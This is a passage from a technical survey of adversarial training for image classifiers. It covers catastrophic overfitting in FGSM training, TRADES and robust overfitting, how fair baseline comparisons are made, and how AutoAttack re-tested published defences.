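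The random start did not eliminate the collapse in either account. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. In tests by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, it raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, though at larger budgets than plain FGSM.

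### Paying to keep the gradients aligned

The remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · average of [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) ) ]

Here η is a random perturbation within the budget and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gradients are aligned, so training keeps the loss nearly linear inside the box and the single FGSM step stays accurate. With GradAlign, FGSM training did not collapse at budgets up to 32/255 or in runs of up to 200 epochs, and it came closer to 10-step PGD training at large budgets.

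The penalty contains gradients, so the weight update needs the gradient of a gradient. Training therefore took about three times as long as plain FGSM training, which removed most of the time saved over PGD training. In a later comparison on CIFAR-10, GradAlign took 5,612 seconds and PGD training about 7,000. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, GradAlign was slower than PGD training. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, report better results in half GradAlign's training time by aligning the class scores instead of the gradients. They also found that they could drop the alignment and just add noise to the image.

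### Warning signs a few hundred batches ahead

Newer methods look for signs of collapse that take less computation to detect. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "abnormal" adversarial examples, which have a lower loss than the original image, like the one at t = 8 in the example above. A few appear before the collapse, and penalising them keeps their number down.

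Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient that FGSM uses with the gradient at the resulting adversarial image. In the example, the slope is +0.38 at the start and −0.42 at the end, so the two gradients have opposite signs. Computing the second gradient takes little extra work, because the backward pass for the weights can continue one layer further to the image, as in free training. In one CIFAR-10 run, the alignment between the gradients began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Their method, SORA, shortens the attack step when the alignment starts to fall and lengthens it again when the alignment recovers. They report that SORA consistently prevents the collapse on several datasets and networks with the same settings.

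In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training. Between two saved versions, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The gradients began to diverge from one another 200 to 300 batches earlier, less than one epoch, so a check at the end of each epoch can easily miss the warning.

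Pan also tracked a slower-changing running average of the weights, which kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the event. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by about 70%. Pan concludes that training does not push the weights back because the loss barely changes. This may depend on the set-up. The training targets were set well below full confidence, which limits how far the loss can fall. In the run from 2020, FGSM accuracy doubled, which suggests that the collapse can bring a real gain on the training attack.

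Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. It works only with a training method whose averaged weights stay robust, and it cannot rescue plain FGSM training. Pan combined it with a one-step method that collapsed in half of its runs, and none of the four runs with the reset ended in collapse. The reset was triggered in only one of them, so there is little direct evidence that it works. Pan acknowledges that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

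Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that a network has learned to react to. On this view, the network recognises the FGSM perturbation and stops relying on the picture.

### One step against many in 2026

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, used more than twenty methods to train models under the same conditions, with one network design per dataset, 100 epochs, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and no extra data. The robust accuracies below were measured on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack and averaged over three runs.

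| Method | Robust accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 |
| NuAT, one step | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| LIET, one step | 49.99% | 2,605 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 |
| Free | 44.34% | 1,979 |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% | 1,902 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 |

NuAT and LIET both train the network to give similar outputs for an image and its altered copies. They come within half a point of PGD training and take about 40% as long. Pan and Yao used weight averaging for the one-step methods, so the fair comparison is with their PGD result that also uses it. They also list PGD training without averaging, at 44.33%, which several one-step methods easily beat.

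The benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best under PGD on validation images, which explains why plain FGSM still scores 37.28%. This selection hides some of the collapses, but they still show in the spread between runs, which was 5.3 points for FGSM from a random start and 25 points for a method called ELLE. The choice of attack also affects the ranking. LIET was ahead of PGD training under 50-step PGD, by 55.97% to 54.17%, but slightly behind it under AutoAttack.

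Pan's method with the reset scored 50.45% on CIFAR-10, about the same as PGD training, and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, slightly above PGD training's 26.90%. It took about half as long. One-step training can therefore match multi-step training at 8/255 on small networks. However, NuAT dropped to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, so a one-step method that works on one dataset may not work on another.

The benchmark does not cover larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% robust accuracy for FGSM training from a random start, even with early stopping, compared with 30.65% for 10-step PGD training. GradAlign closed only part of this gap.

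### Overfitting to the attack or to the images

Overfitting usually means that a model does well on its training images and worse on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, the network fails under PGD even on its training images, because it has overfitted to the FGSM attack used in training. More training images would not necessarily help, since FGSM would still miss the same errors on them.

Networks trained with PGD can also overfit in the ordinary way, with robust accuracy falling on test images while it still rises on training images. Running PGD on the training images distinguishes this from the sudden collapse of one-step training. Preventing the collapse does not prevent ordinary overfitting. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with GradAlign for more than 30 epochs, the network never collapsed, but its robust accuracy on test images still declined slightly.

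## The early-stopped PGD baseline that matched newer methods

In 2019, TRADES reported almost ten percentage points more robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the PGD-trained network of 2017. A year later, another team matched TRADES with ordinary PGD training, mainly by keeping a copy of the network from the middle of the run instead of the end. That comparison was also flawed, because the two methods used different values of a minor training setting.

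### Two terms instead of one

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide robust error into two parts. The first counts images that the network misclassifies even when unmodified. The second counts images that it classifies correctly but would misclassify after some permitted change. They call the second part the boundary error because these images lie too close to the decision boundary.

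Reducing one part can increase the other. In the paper's toy example, the inputs are points on a line and the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that learns every strip makes no errors on unmodified points, but an attacker can push any point into the neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

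TRADES gives each part its own term in the training loss:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. This term penalises any change in the prediction under attack, whether or not the prediction was correct, so it needs no label. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance between the terms.

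Suppose one two-class network gives the correct class a 90% probability on an original image and 60% on its worst altered version, while another gives 70% and 65%. The first network has an ordinary loss of 0.11 and a divergence of 0.23, and the second has 0.36 and 0.01. The first has the lower total when β = 1 (0.33 against 0.36), but the second does when β = 6 (0.39 against 1.46).

During training, PGD now searches for the image that maximises the divergence instead of the loss on the true label. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original image, so the search starts from a tiny random shift of that image.

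Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network and 20-step PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β grows, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while raising it from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raises robust accuracy by only 2.4.

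The main TRADES result came from a wide network trained with β = 6. It had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the network Mądry and colleagues had released. Running the attack for 1,000 steps lowered the TRADES figure only to 56.43%. The method also won the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attackers needed perturbations 11.41% larger on average to fool it than to fool the runner-up.

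### The best checkpoint comes early

PGD training usually starts with a high learning rate and divides it by ten once or twice. The standard 200-epoch schedule for CIFAR-10 does this at epochs 100 and 150. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tested the network throughout such a run. Robust accuracy on test images jumped after the first drop in the learning rate and peaked shortly afterwards. It then declined for most of the remaining epochs while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, a pattern they named robust overfitting.

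The same pattern appeared on several datasets. In the table, "best" is the highest test accuracy of any checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and "final" is the average test accuracy over the last five epochs. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
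| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| SVHN, l-infinity, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet result came from continuing to train a model that another group had released. The model's accuracy fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch, so the size of its decline is uncertain.

Researchers can't detect the problem from clean accuracy, which rose slightly on CIFAR-10 with the l-infinity budget, from 86.1% at the best checkpoint to 86.6% at the final one. Ordinary image classifiers also tend to keep improving with longer training, which may explain why researchers had routinely trained robust networks to the end.

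Rice and colleagues then compared their best PGD-trained checkpoint with TRADES, using the same 20-step attack as the TRADES paper. The checkpoint kept 57.7% accuracy, slightly more than the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Under Rice and colleagues' own, somewhat stronger version of PGD, the checkpoint kept 56.8% and TRADES 55.0%. They say both networks had the same architecture, but they give its depth as 28 layers, while Zhang and colleagues give 34.

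TRADES had also benefited from early stopping. Its released code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops one epoch later. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end of a 200-epoch schedule, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. The 2017 network had trained for all 200 epochs, so the original comparison was between an early-stopped network and one that had probably passed its peak. In Rice and colleagues' runs, early stopping raised the robust accuracy of PGD training by 8.2 points, which is most of the 9.6-point lead that TRADES had claimed over it.

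Rice and colleagues also tried lowering the learning rate gradually, either linearly or along a cosine curve, but the model still overfitted with every version and reached a lower peak than with the sudden drop. Wider networks did better at both the best and the final checkpoint, but the gap between those checkpoints remained.

### Choosing a checkpoint without the test images

Measuring every checkpoint on the test images and reporting the highest score tends to overstate robustness. With 10,000 test images and a true robust accuracy of 50%, chance typically moves the measured figure by about half a percentage point. If 20 equally good checkpoints had independent errors, the best score would be about 0.9 points too high on average. Checkpoints from one run share many mistakes, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it grows as researchers try more checkpoints and settings.

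The 57.7% result depended on this kind of selection. To check how much it mattered, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images as a validation set and chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on them under PGD. On a smaller network, this checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images and the best checkpoint in hindsight had 53.3%, so the inflation in this run was only about 0.2 points. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the validation set can reveal an eight-point decline but can't reliably rank two neighbouring epochs.

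### Settings that matter as much as the method

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* lists the training settings behind 21 methods tested on CIFAR-10. They ran for anywhere from 30 to 300 epochs, with between 32 and 256 images per batch. They also used three different values of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The last of these turned out to matter a great deal. The following results are for PGD training of one wide network, with the checkpoint chosen by its accuracy under 10-step PGD:

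| Weight decay | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Weight decay hardly affects clean accuracy, so a researcher who tuned it on unmodified images would have no reason to prefer one value. But it changes robust accuracy under PGD by seven points, more than the gain reported for many new methods.

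This also affects the comparison by Rice and colleagues. They trained with a weight decay of 0.0005, while TRADES and the 2017 network had used 0.0002. Early stopping removed one advantage TRADES had, but PGD training now had the better weight decay.

The effect of batch size depends on the learning rate. With the learning rate fixed at 0.1, accuracy under PGD was 56.60% for batches of 128 images and 50.17% for batches of 512. Raising the learning rate to 0.4 for the larger batches brought accuracy back up to 55.49%. On a smaller network, switching from the usual optimiser, gradient descent with momentum, to Adam lowered accuracy from 53.58% to 48.87%.

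Some training settings barely reduce robustness when tested with PGD but reduce it more under a stronger attack. One technique stops the PGD search early during training, which produces weaker adversarial images. In one test, it raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.56%, while accuracy fell by only 0.4 points under 10-step PGD but by 2.5 points under AutoAttack. A team that tested only with PGD would have reported higher clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness.

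### Remedies for robust overfitting

Early stopping avoids the decline, but it gives up whatever the network could have learned in the second half of training. Rice and colleagues therefore tried several standard remedies for overfitting on the smaller network that had reached 53.1% with validation-based stopping. These included cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

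| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the absolute size of the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on the squared size of the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

None of these made it safe to train to the end, and only the extra images clearly raised peak robust accuracy. The team used 500,000 of them, labelled by an ordinary classifier rather than by people. With these images, robust accuracy varied by several points between late epochs, so the team still needed early stopping to get the full benefit.

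Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, proposed a remedy that changes the training objective. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the network's weights as well as its images:

min over θ of max over v of ρ(θ + v)

Here ρ is the average loss on PGD examples, and v is a small shift in the weights. In each layer, the size of v is at most a fixed fraction of the size of the weights, for example 0.5%. For every batch, the method first runs PGD on the images. It then moves the weights one step in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch, computes the weight update at this shifted position, and removes the shift. This adds about 8% to the training time.

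With AWP, a small residual network on CIFAR-10 had 54.73% robust accuracy at the end of 200 epochs, compared with 44.44% without it. On CIFAR-100, the best accuracy rose from 27.22% to 30.71%, and the final accuracy was only 0.4 points below the best. AWP also raised the accuracy of TRADES under AutoAttack from 53.08% to 56.17% on a wide CIFAR-10 network.

Another remedy is weight averaging, which improved PGD training by about six points in Pan and Yao's benchmark. That benchmark already uses validation images to pick the best checkpoint, so the improvement goes beyond what early stopping alone provides.

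### Why accuracy on new images falls

Wu and colleagues explain robust overfitting by the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. If the loss on new images is a slightly shifted copy of the loss on the training images, the shift raises the loss only a little for a network at the bottom of a wide, flat valley, but sharply for one in a narrow valley.

To test this, they shifted the weights of trained networks in random directions and measured how quickly the loss rose on adversarial examples generated anew at each shifted position. Earlier studies had found no clear connection, but they had reused the examples built for the original weights, which understated the loss. In the new measurements, the loss surface stayed flat until about epoch 103, when test robustness peaked, and then became steadily sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. By the end, one network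 had 84% robust accuracy on its training images and 43% on test images.

Flatness correlates more closely with that gap than with robustness itself. Of the methods compared, early-stopped PGD training had the flattest surface but not the best test accuracy, because its accuracy on the training images was only about 60%. AWP provides stronger evidence than these correlations because it flattens the surface directly, and the gap shrinks. But limiting the weights in this way could also make it harder for the network to memorise training images, so the experiment does not prove that flatness is the cause. Random weight shifts of similar size had almost no effect.

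Another explanation is that 50,000 images are too few. Rice and colleagues mention earlier arguments that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, and their run with extra images showed no severe overfitting. The two explanations are compatible, since Wu and colleagues found that training with extra unlabelled images also gave a flatter surface.

Excess network size is a less likely cause of the overfitting, because wider networks were more robust at every stage. Low weight decay contributes to it. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, networks with low weight decay learned faster and overfitted sooner. Even when the learning rate dropped early enough to avoid overfitting, a higher weight decay of 0.0005 gave the most robust network.

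### When TRADES masks its own gradients

The second term of TRADES resembles the penalty in adversarial logit pairing, a defence that failed against longer attacks in 2018, so it could encourage masking in the same way. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that logit pairing uses different quantities in its attack and its penalty, whereas TRADES uses the divergence for both.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that this does not always prevent masking. They trained small residual networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3, changing only the random seed. Two of the resulting networks scored as follows:

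| Attack | Normal run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The second network is more accurate on unmodified images and under PGD, but only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, finds many errors that PGD misses. Early stopping based on PGD would not have caught this, because both checkpoints had been chosen for their PGD accuracy on validation images. Choosing between the two networks by PGD accuracy would also have favored the less robust one.

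Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if its PGD accuracy was at least 8 points above its accuracy under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100 with β = 1, all 30 runs were masked. With β = 3, masking depended on batch size, occurring in all ten runs with batches of 128, seven of ten with batches of 256, and none with batches of 512. With β = 6, only one run in 30 was masked. On CIFAR-10, masking occurred in one of six runs at β = 1 and in none at β = 3 or 6. The original TRADES result used CIFAR-10 and β = 6, so these findings give little reason to doubt it.

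These runs kept the learning rate constant. When Li and colleagues lowered it during training, as researchers usually do, the β = 3 runs were normal, but all three β = 1 runs were still masked. Those three averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

Several measurements link the masking to the divergence term. When the masking began in one run, the gradient of this term spiked while the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed fairly steady. In some epochs, the network classified the altered training images more accurately than the originals, so the training attack was no longer effective.

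Li and colleagues also used the gradient at the end of each attack to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the permitted box. The estimate is zero if the attack has converged. In the masked run it jumped at epoch 102, although PGD accuracy fluctuated only slightly. Whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold, they add random noise to the images in ten batches, and they never select a checkpoint from such an epoch. AWP did not solve the problem, but with this remedy, average accuracy under AutoAttack on the seeds that had produced masked networks rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in normal runs.

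*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) includes the same estimate in a quick screening step before slower attacks. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations flagged by the screening did have masking.

### What a fair baseline requires

The measured advantage of TRADES over PGD training depends on which conditions are the same for both methods. The table compares wide networks on CIFAR-10, using results from Zhang and colleagues, Rice and colleagues, and *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*.

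| Conditions | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight decay, only TRADES stopped early, 20-step PGD | 47.04% | 56.61% |
| Both stopped early, PGD training with higher weight decay, stronger PGD | 56.8% | 55.0% |
| Both stopped early, same weight decay of 0.0005, AutoAttack | 52.19% | 53.83% |

The last row is the fairest comparison. TRADES is 1.6 points more robust, but its clean accuracy is 2.0 points lower (84.04% compared with 86.07%), which a comparison of robust accuracy alone would miss. Wu and colleagues found a smaller robustness advantage of about half a point under AutoAttack. TRADES offers a different balance between clean and robust accuracy, but most of the gain claimed in 2019 came from the stopping rule.

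A fair baseline uses the same architecture, training data and perturbation budget as the new method. Even rounding the budget may matter. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, one TRADES configuration scored 54.64% under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.031 and 53.80% with 8/255 (about 0.0314). Part of this difference could be chance.

Both methods also need the same amount of tuning, though the best settings for each may differ. For example, a weight decay of 0.0005 suits ReLU networks but made networks with some other activation functions much worse. If a team tries twenty combinations of settings for its own method but copies the baseline's from an old paper, the search alone could produce the reported gain.

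The stopping rule should be the same for both methods and use validation images. The final test needs stronger attacks than the one used to select the checkpoint, including at least one that does not rely on gradients. It should also cover several random seeds, because a single run can miss a failure like the one in TRADES, which at some settings affected seven of ten runs while the other three looked normal.

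## AutoAttack and the re-testing of published defences

By 2020, readers could not infer much about a defence from its published PGD score, because its true robust accuracy could be slightly lower or close to zero. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run on a classifier without choosing any settings. They used it to re-test more than 50 published models.

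### A step size that adapts to progress

Plain PGD uses a fixed step size. With a large step, the attack crosses the permitted box quickly but can keep jumping over a narrow peak in the loss. With a small step, it may spend the whole run climbing the nearest peak. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven different step sizes on the 2017 networks and on TRADES. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at extremely small step sizes, which gave no better results. An attack with 1,000 steps may therefore be hardly stronger than one with 50. It can also pass the usual convergence check, because accuracy has stopped falling, even though another step size would have found more errors.

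Auto-PGD, their replacement, starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the box, and makes it smaller only when progress slows. With 100 steps in total, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

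After each halving, the search returns to the image with the highest loss so far. With a budget of 8, for example, the step size starts at 16. If only 12 of the first 22 steps (55%) raise the loss, the step size drops to 8. Halving at every checkpoint would bring the step size down to 1/16.

The early steps therefore explore the whole box, and the later ones refine the best result. The schedule scales with the number of steps, so a run of 1,000 steps first checks its progress after step 220. In Croce and Hein's tests, longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but ended with a higher loss. Auto-PGD also adds momentum by combining 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move in each update.

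### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

PGD's other weakness is the cross-entropy loss. Write z for the logits (the raw class scores), p for the probabilities and y for the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓz_y + sum over i ≠ y of p_i · ∇ₓz_i

If the network gives the correct class a probability p_y close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, so the whole gradient is close to zero. A small gradient alone does not weaken the attack, because PGD under an l-infinity budget uses only the sign of each entry. But computers store these numbers with limited precision, and a small enough entry is rounded to exactly zero. PGD then leaves that pixel unchanged, because zero has no sign.

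Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the logits 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. Its probability is 98.2%, and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 keeps their order, so the network still gives every image the same label. But the strongest wrong class now has a probability of about 10 to the power of −174, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient becomes zero too, so PGD has no direction to follow, although the network is just as easy to fool as before.

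Croce and Hein replace cross-entropy with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = − ( z_y − highest wrong logit ) / ( highest logit − third-highest logit )

For the logits 10, 6 and 2, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or −0.5. For 1,000, 600 and 200, it is −400/800, which is also −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss is between −1 and 0 while the network classifies the image correctly, and becomes positive when it makes an error. The CW loss uses only the difference between the scores, so it depends on their scale and goes from −4 to −400 in this example.

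In one published CIFAR-10 defence, almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, even though nobody had multiplied the logits. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%. Auto-PGD reduced this only to 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss, but to 41.16% with the ratio loss. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective against this defence.

Croce and Hein also compared the losses and step rules on 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness. The PGD row shows results for the fixed-step version that was most often the strongest. That version also used momentum.

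| Average robust accuracy | Cross-entropy | CW loss | Ratio loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, fixed step size | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

On average, changing the loss had a larger effect than changing the step rule. Replacing cross-entropy lowered the PGD result by more than four points, while switching to Auto-PGD lowered it by at most one or two. The CW and ratio losses performed similarly on average, but on individual networks the CW loss was up to 21 points worse and at most 5 points better.

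AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the ratio loss, which aims at one wrong class at a time, as MultiTargeted does. This form replaces the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. Without this change, if the target were the third-ranked class, the numerator and denominator would be equal and the loss would stay at −1 however the attacker changed the input. On datasets other than MNIST, the targeted attack was stronger than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 networks, in one case by more than 12 points.

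### Four attacks on every image

The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image and aims for the nearest point on the other side. Suppose the correct class leads a wrong one by 0.5, and the absolute values of the entries in this lead's gradient add up to 20. If the lead were linear, changing every colour value by 0.5/20, or 0.025, would remove it. This is below the budget of 8/255, so the attack would succeed. A real boundary is curved, so FAB must repeat the estimate.

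The original FAB needs a separate gradient for every class, which takes too much time and memory on ImageNet. AutoAttack therefore uses a version that considers one wrong class at a time. Both of AutoAttack's targeted attacks use the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

The fourth attack is Square Attack, the random search that recolours small squares and uses no gradients.

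| Attack | Effort per image |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | One run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with the targeted ratio loss | Nine runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Nine runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | One run of up to 5,000 queries |

The attacks run in this order, and each one receives only the images that the earlier ones failed on. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. One re-tested defence keeps only the largest values in each layer. On their own, the four attacks left it with 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% accuracy. The third attack, FAB, did not fool it on any image, since its clean accuracy was also 79.28%. Together, the attacks left 18.50%, less than any one attack did, because they succeeded on partly different images.

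### What the re-test found

Croce and Hein tested 49 models that always give the same output for the same image. AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper on 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. On the remaining model, AutoAttack measured 52.84%, compared with a published 52.81%, a difference of three images. The team that trained this model had used an attack that required far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

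The following networks all come from CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 or 0.031.

| Defence | Published | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training with early stopping | 58% | 53.42% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| PGD training, 2017 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| FGSM training from a random start | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| Free training | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% |
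| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Keeping only the largest values | 52.4% | 18.50% |
| Restricting the hidden space | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 0.26% |
| A new training loss, without adversarial training | 31.4% | 0.00% |

The networks in the first five rows each lost about three to five points, so their robustness had been overestimated, but the defences were not broken. The 2017 network held up well. An attack combining MultiTargeted with PGD had already reduced it to 44.03%, and AutoAttack came within one image of that result without being tuned for this network. The early-stopped network is twice as wide as the TRADES one, so those two rows are not a fair comparison of the training methods.

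The re-test also changed the ranking of the defences. The 2017 network had a published figure of 47.04% and scored 44.04% under AutoAttack. Seven of the 25 networks tested at 8/255 had higher published figures than the 2017 network but lower AutoAttack scores. These included the networks trained with feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training, which had appeared to be large advances over PGD training.

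Six of the 49 models fell below 2% accuracy, including both versions of the ensemble of diverse networks that Tramèr and colleagues broke by hand. Another was an MNIST defence whose accuracy dropped from a published 64.25% to zero.

Some of these failures depended on a single choice, such as the attack's loss. The network with the new training loss kept 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 0% against Auto-PGD with the targeted ratio loss. The ratio-loss attack was the most reliable of the four, and was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model. The other three were behind by up to 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Square Attack was usually weak on colour images, but on all nine MNIST models it reduced accuracy at least as much as any of the other three.

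AutoAttack still overestimates the robustness of some networks. The 2017 MNIST network kept 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but attackers on the public leaderboard eventually reduced it to 88.00%, a difference of 50 images. Croce and Hein compared AutoAttack's result for another MNIST network, 93.96%, with a mathematical proof that its accuracy under attack was at least 93.32%. AutoAttack therefore overestimated that network's robustness by at most 0.64 percentage points.

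They also tested classifiers that make random choices. For these, AutoAttack averages each Auto-PGD gradient over 20 draws and leaves out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a slight change in the classifier can make them fail. All nine measured accuracies were lower than published, seven of them by more than 10 points. However, six of the nine published figures are estimates, because the original paper gave only graphs.

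The sample of defences may be too favourable, because some research groups did not reply or could not supply a model. Croce and Hein also had to retrain a few networks from the published code. But neither problem can explain why the robust accuracy of a downloaded network fell from 31.4% to zero.

### When the test becomes the target

A fixed test can lose its value once researchers develop defences with it in mind, as happened with PGD. This can happen even when the researchers are honest. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a defence and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score. If AutoAttack misses more errors on some versions than on others, this choice favours the versions on which it misses more.

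Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. Croce, Hein and others present a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). To catch weaknesses that AutoAttack misses, they invite outside researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks, and they list the AutoAttack score alongside the lowest accuracy that anyone has found.

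They also added a warning to the software. It appears if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points (more than 20 images on CIFAR-10) after the three gradient-based attacks have finished. Such a drop is a sign of gradient masking. Other warnings appear if the classifier has zero gradients, makes random choices or runs an optimisation loop for each image.

The defence that keeps only the largest values prompted the first warning. Square Attack had lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points after the other attacks, so Croce and colleagues ran it again with 30 restarts, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. An attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed by hand had reduced accuracy to only 0.16% on a network with the same type of defence. AutoAttack therefore showed that the published 52.4% was wrong, but its own figure of 18.50% was also much too high.

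The warning depends on Square Attack succeeding, so a defence that stops both the gradient-based attacks and Square Attack's random search will not trigger it. The absence of a warning is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack by someone who understands the defence.

### Two halves of a loss that pull apart

Even without any knowledge of the particular defence, other attacks can find errors that AutoAttack misses. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) start from the margin loss, which an attacker can raise by increasing the highest wrong score or lowering the correct one. Sometimes these two aims require opposite changes to the image, and the attack follows the one with the steeper gradient even if that doesn't lead to an error.

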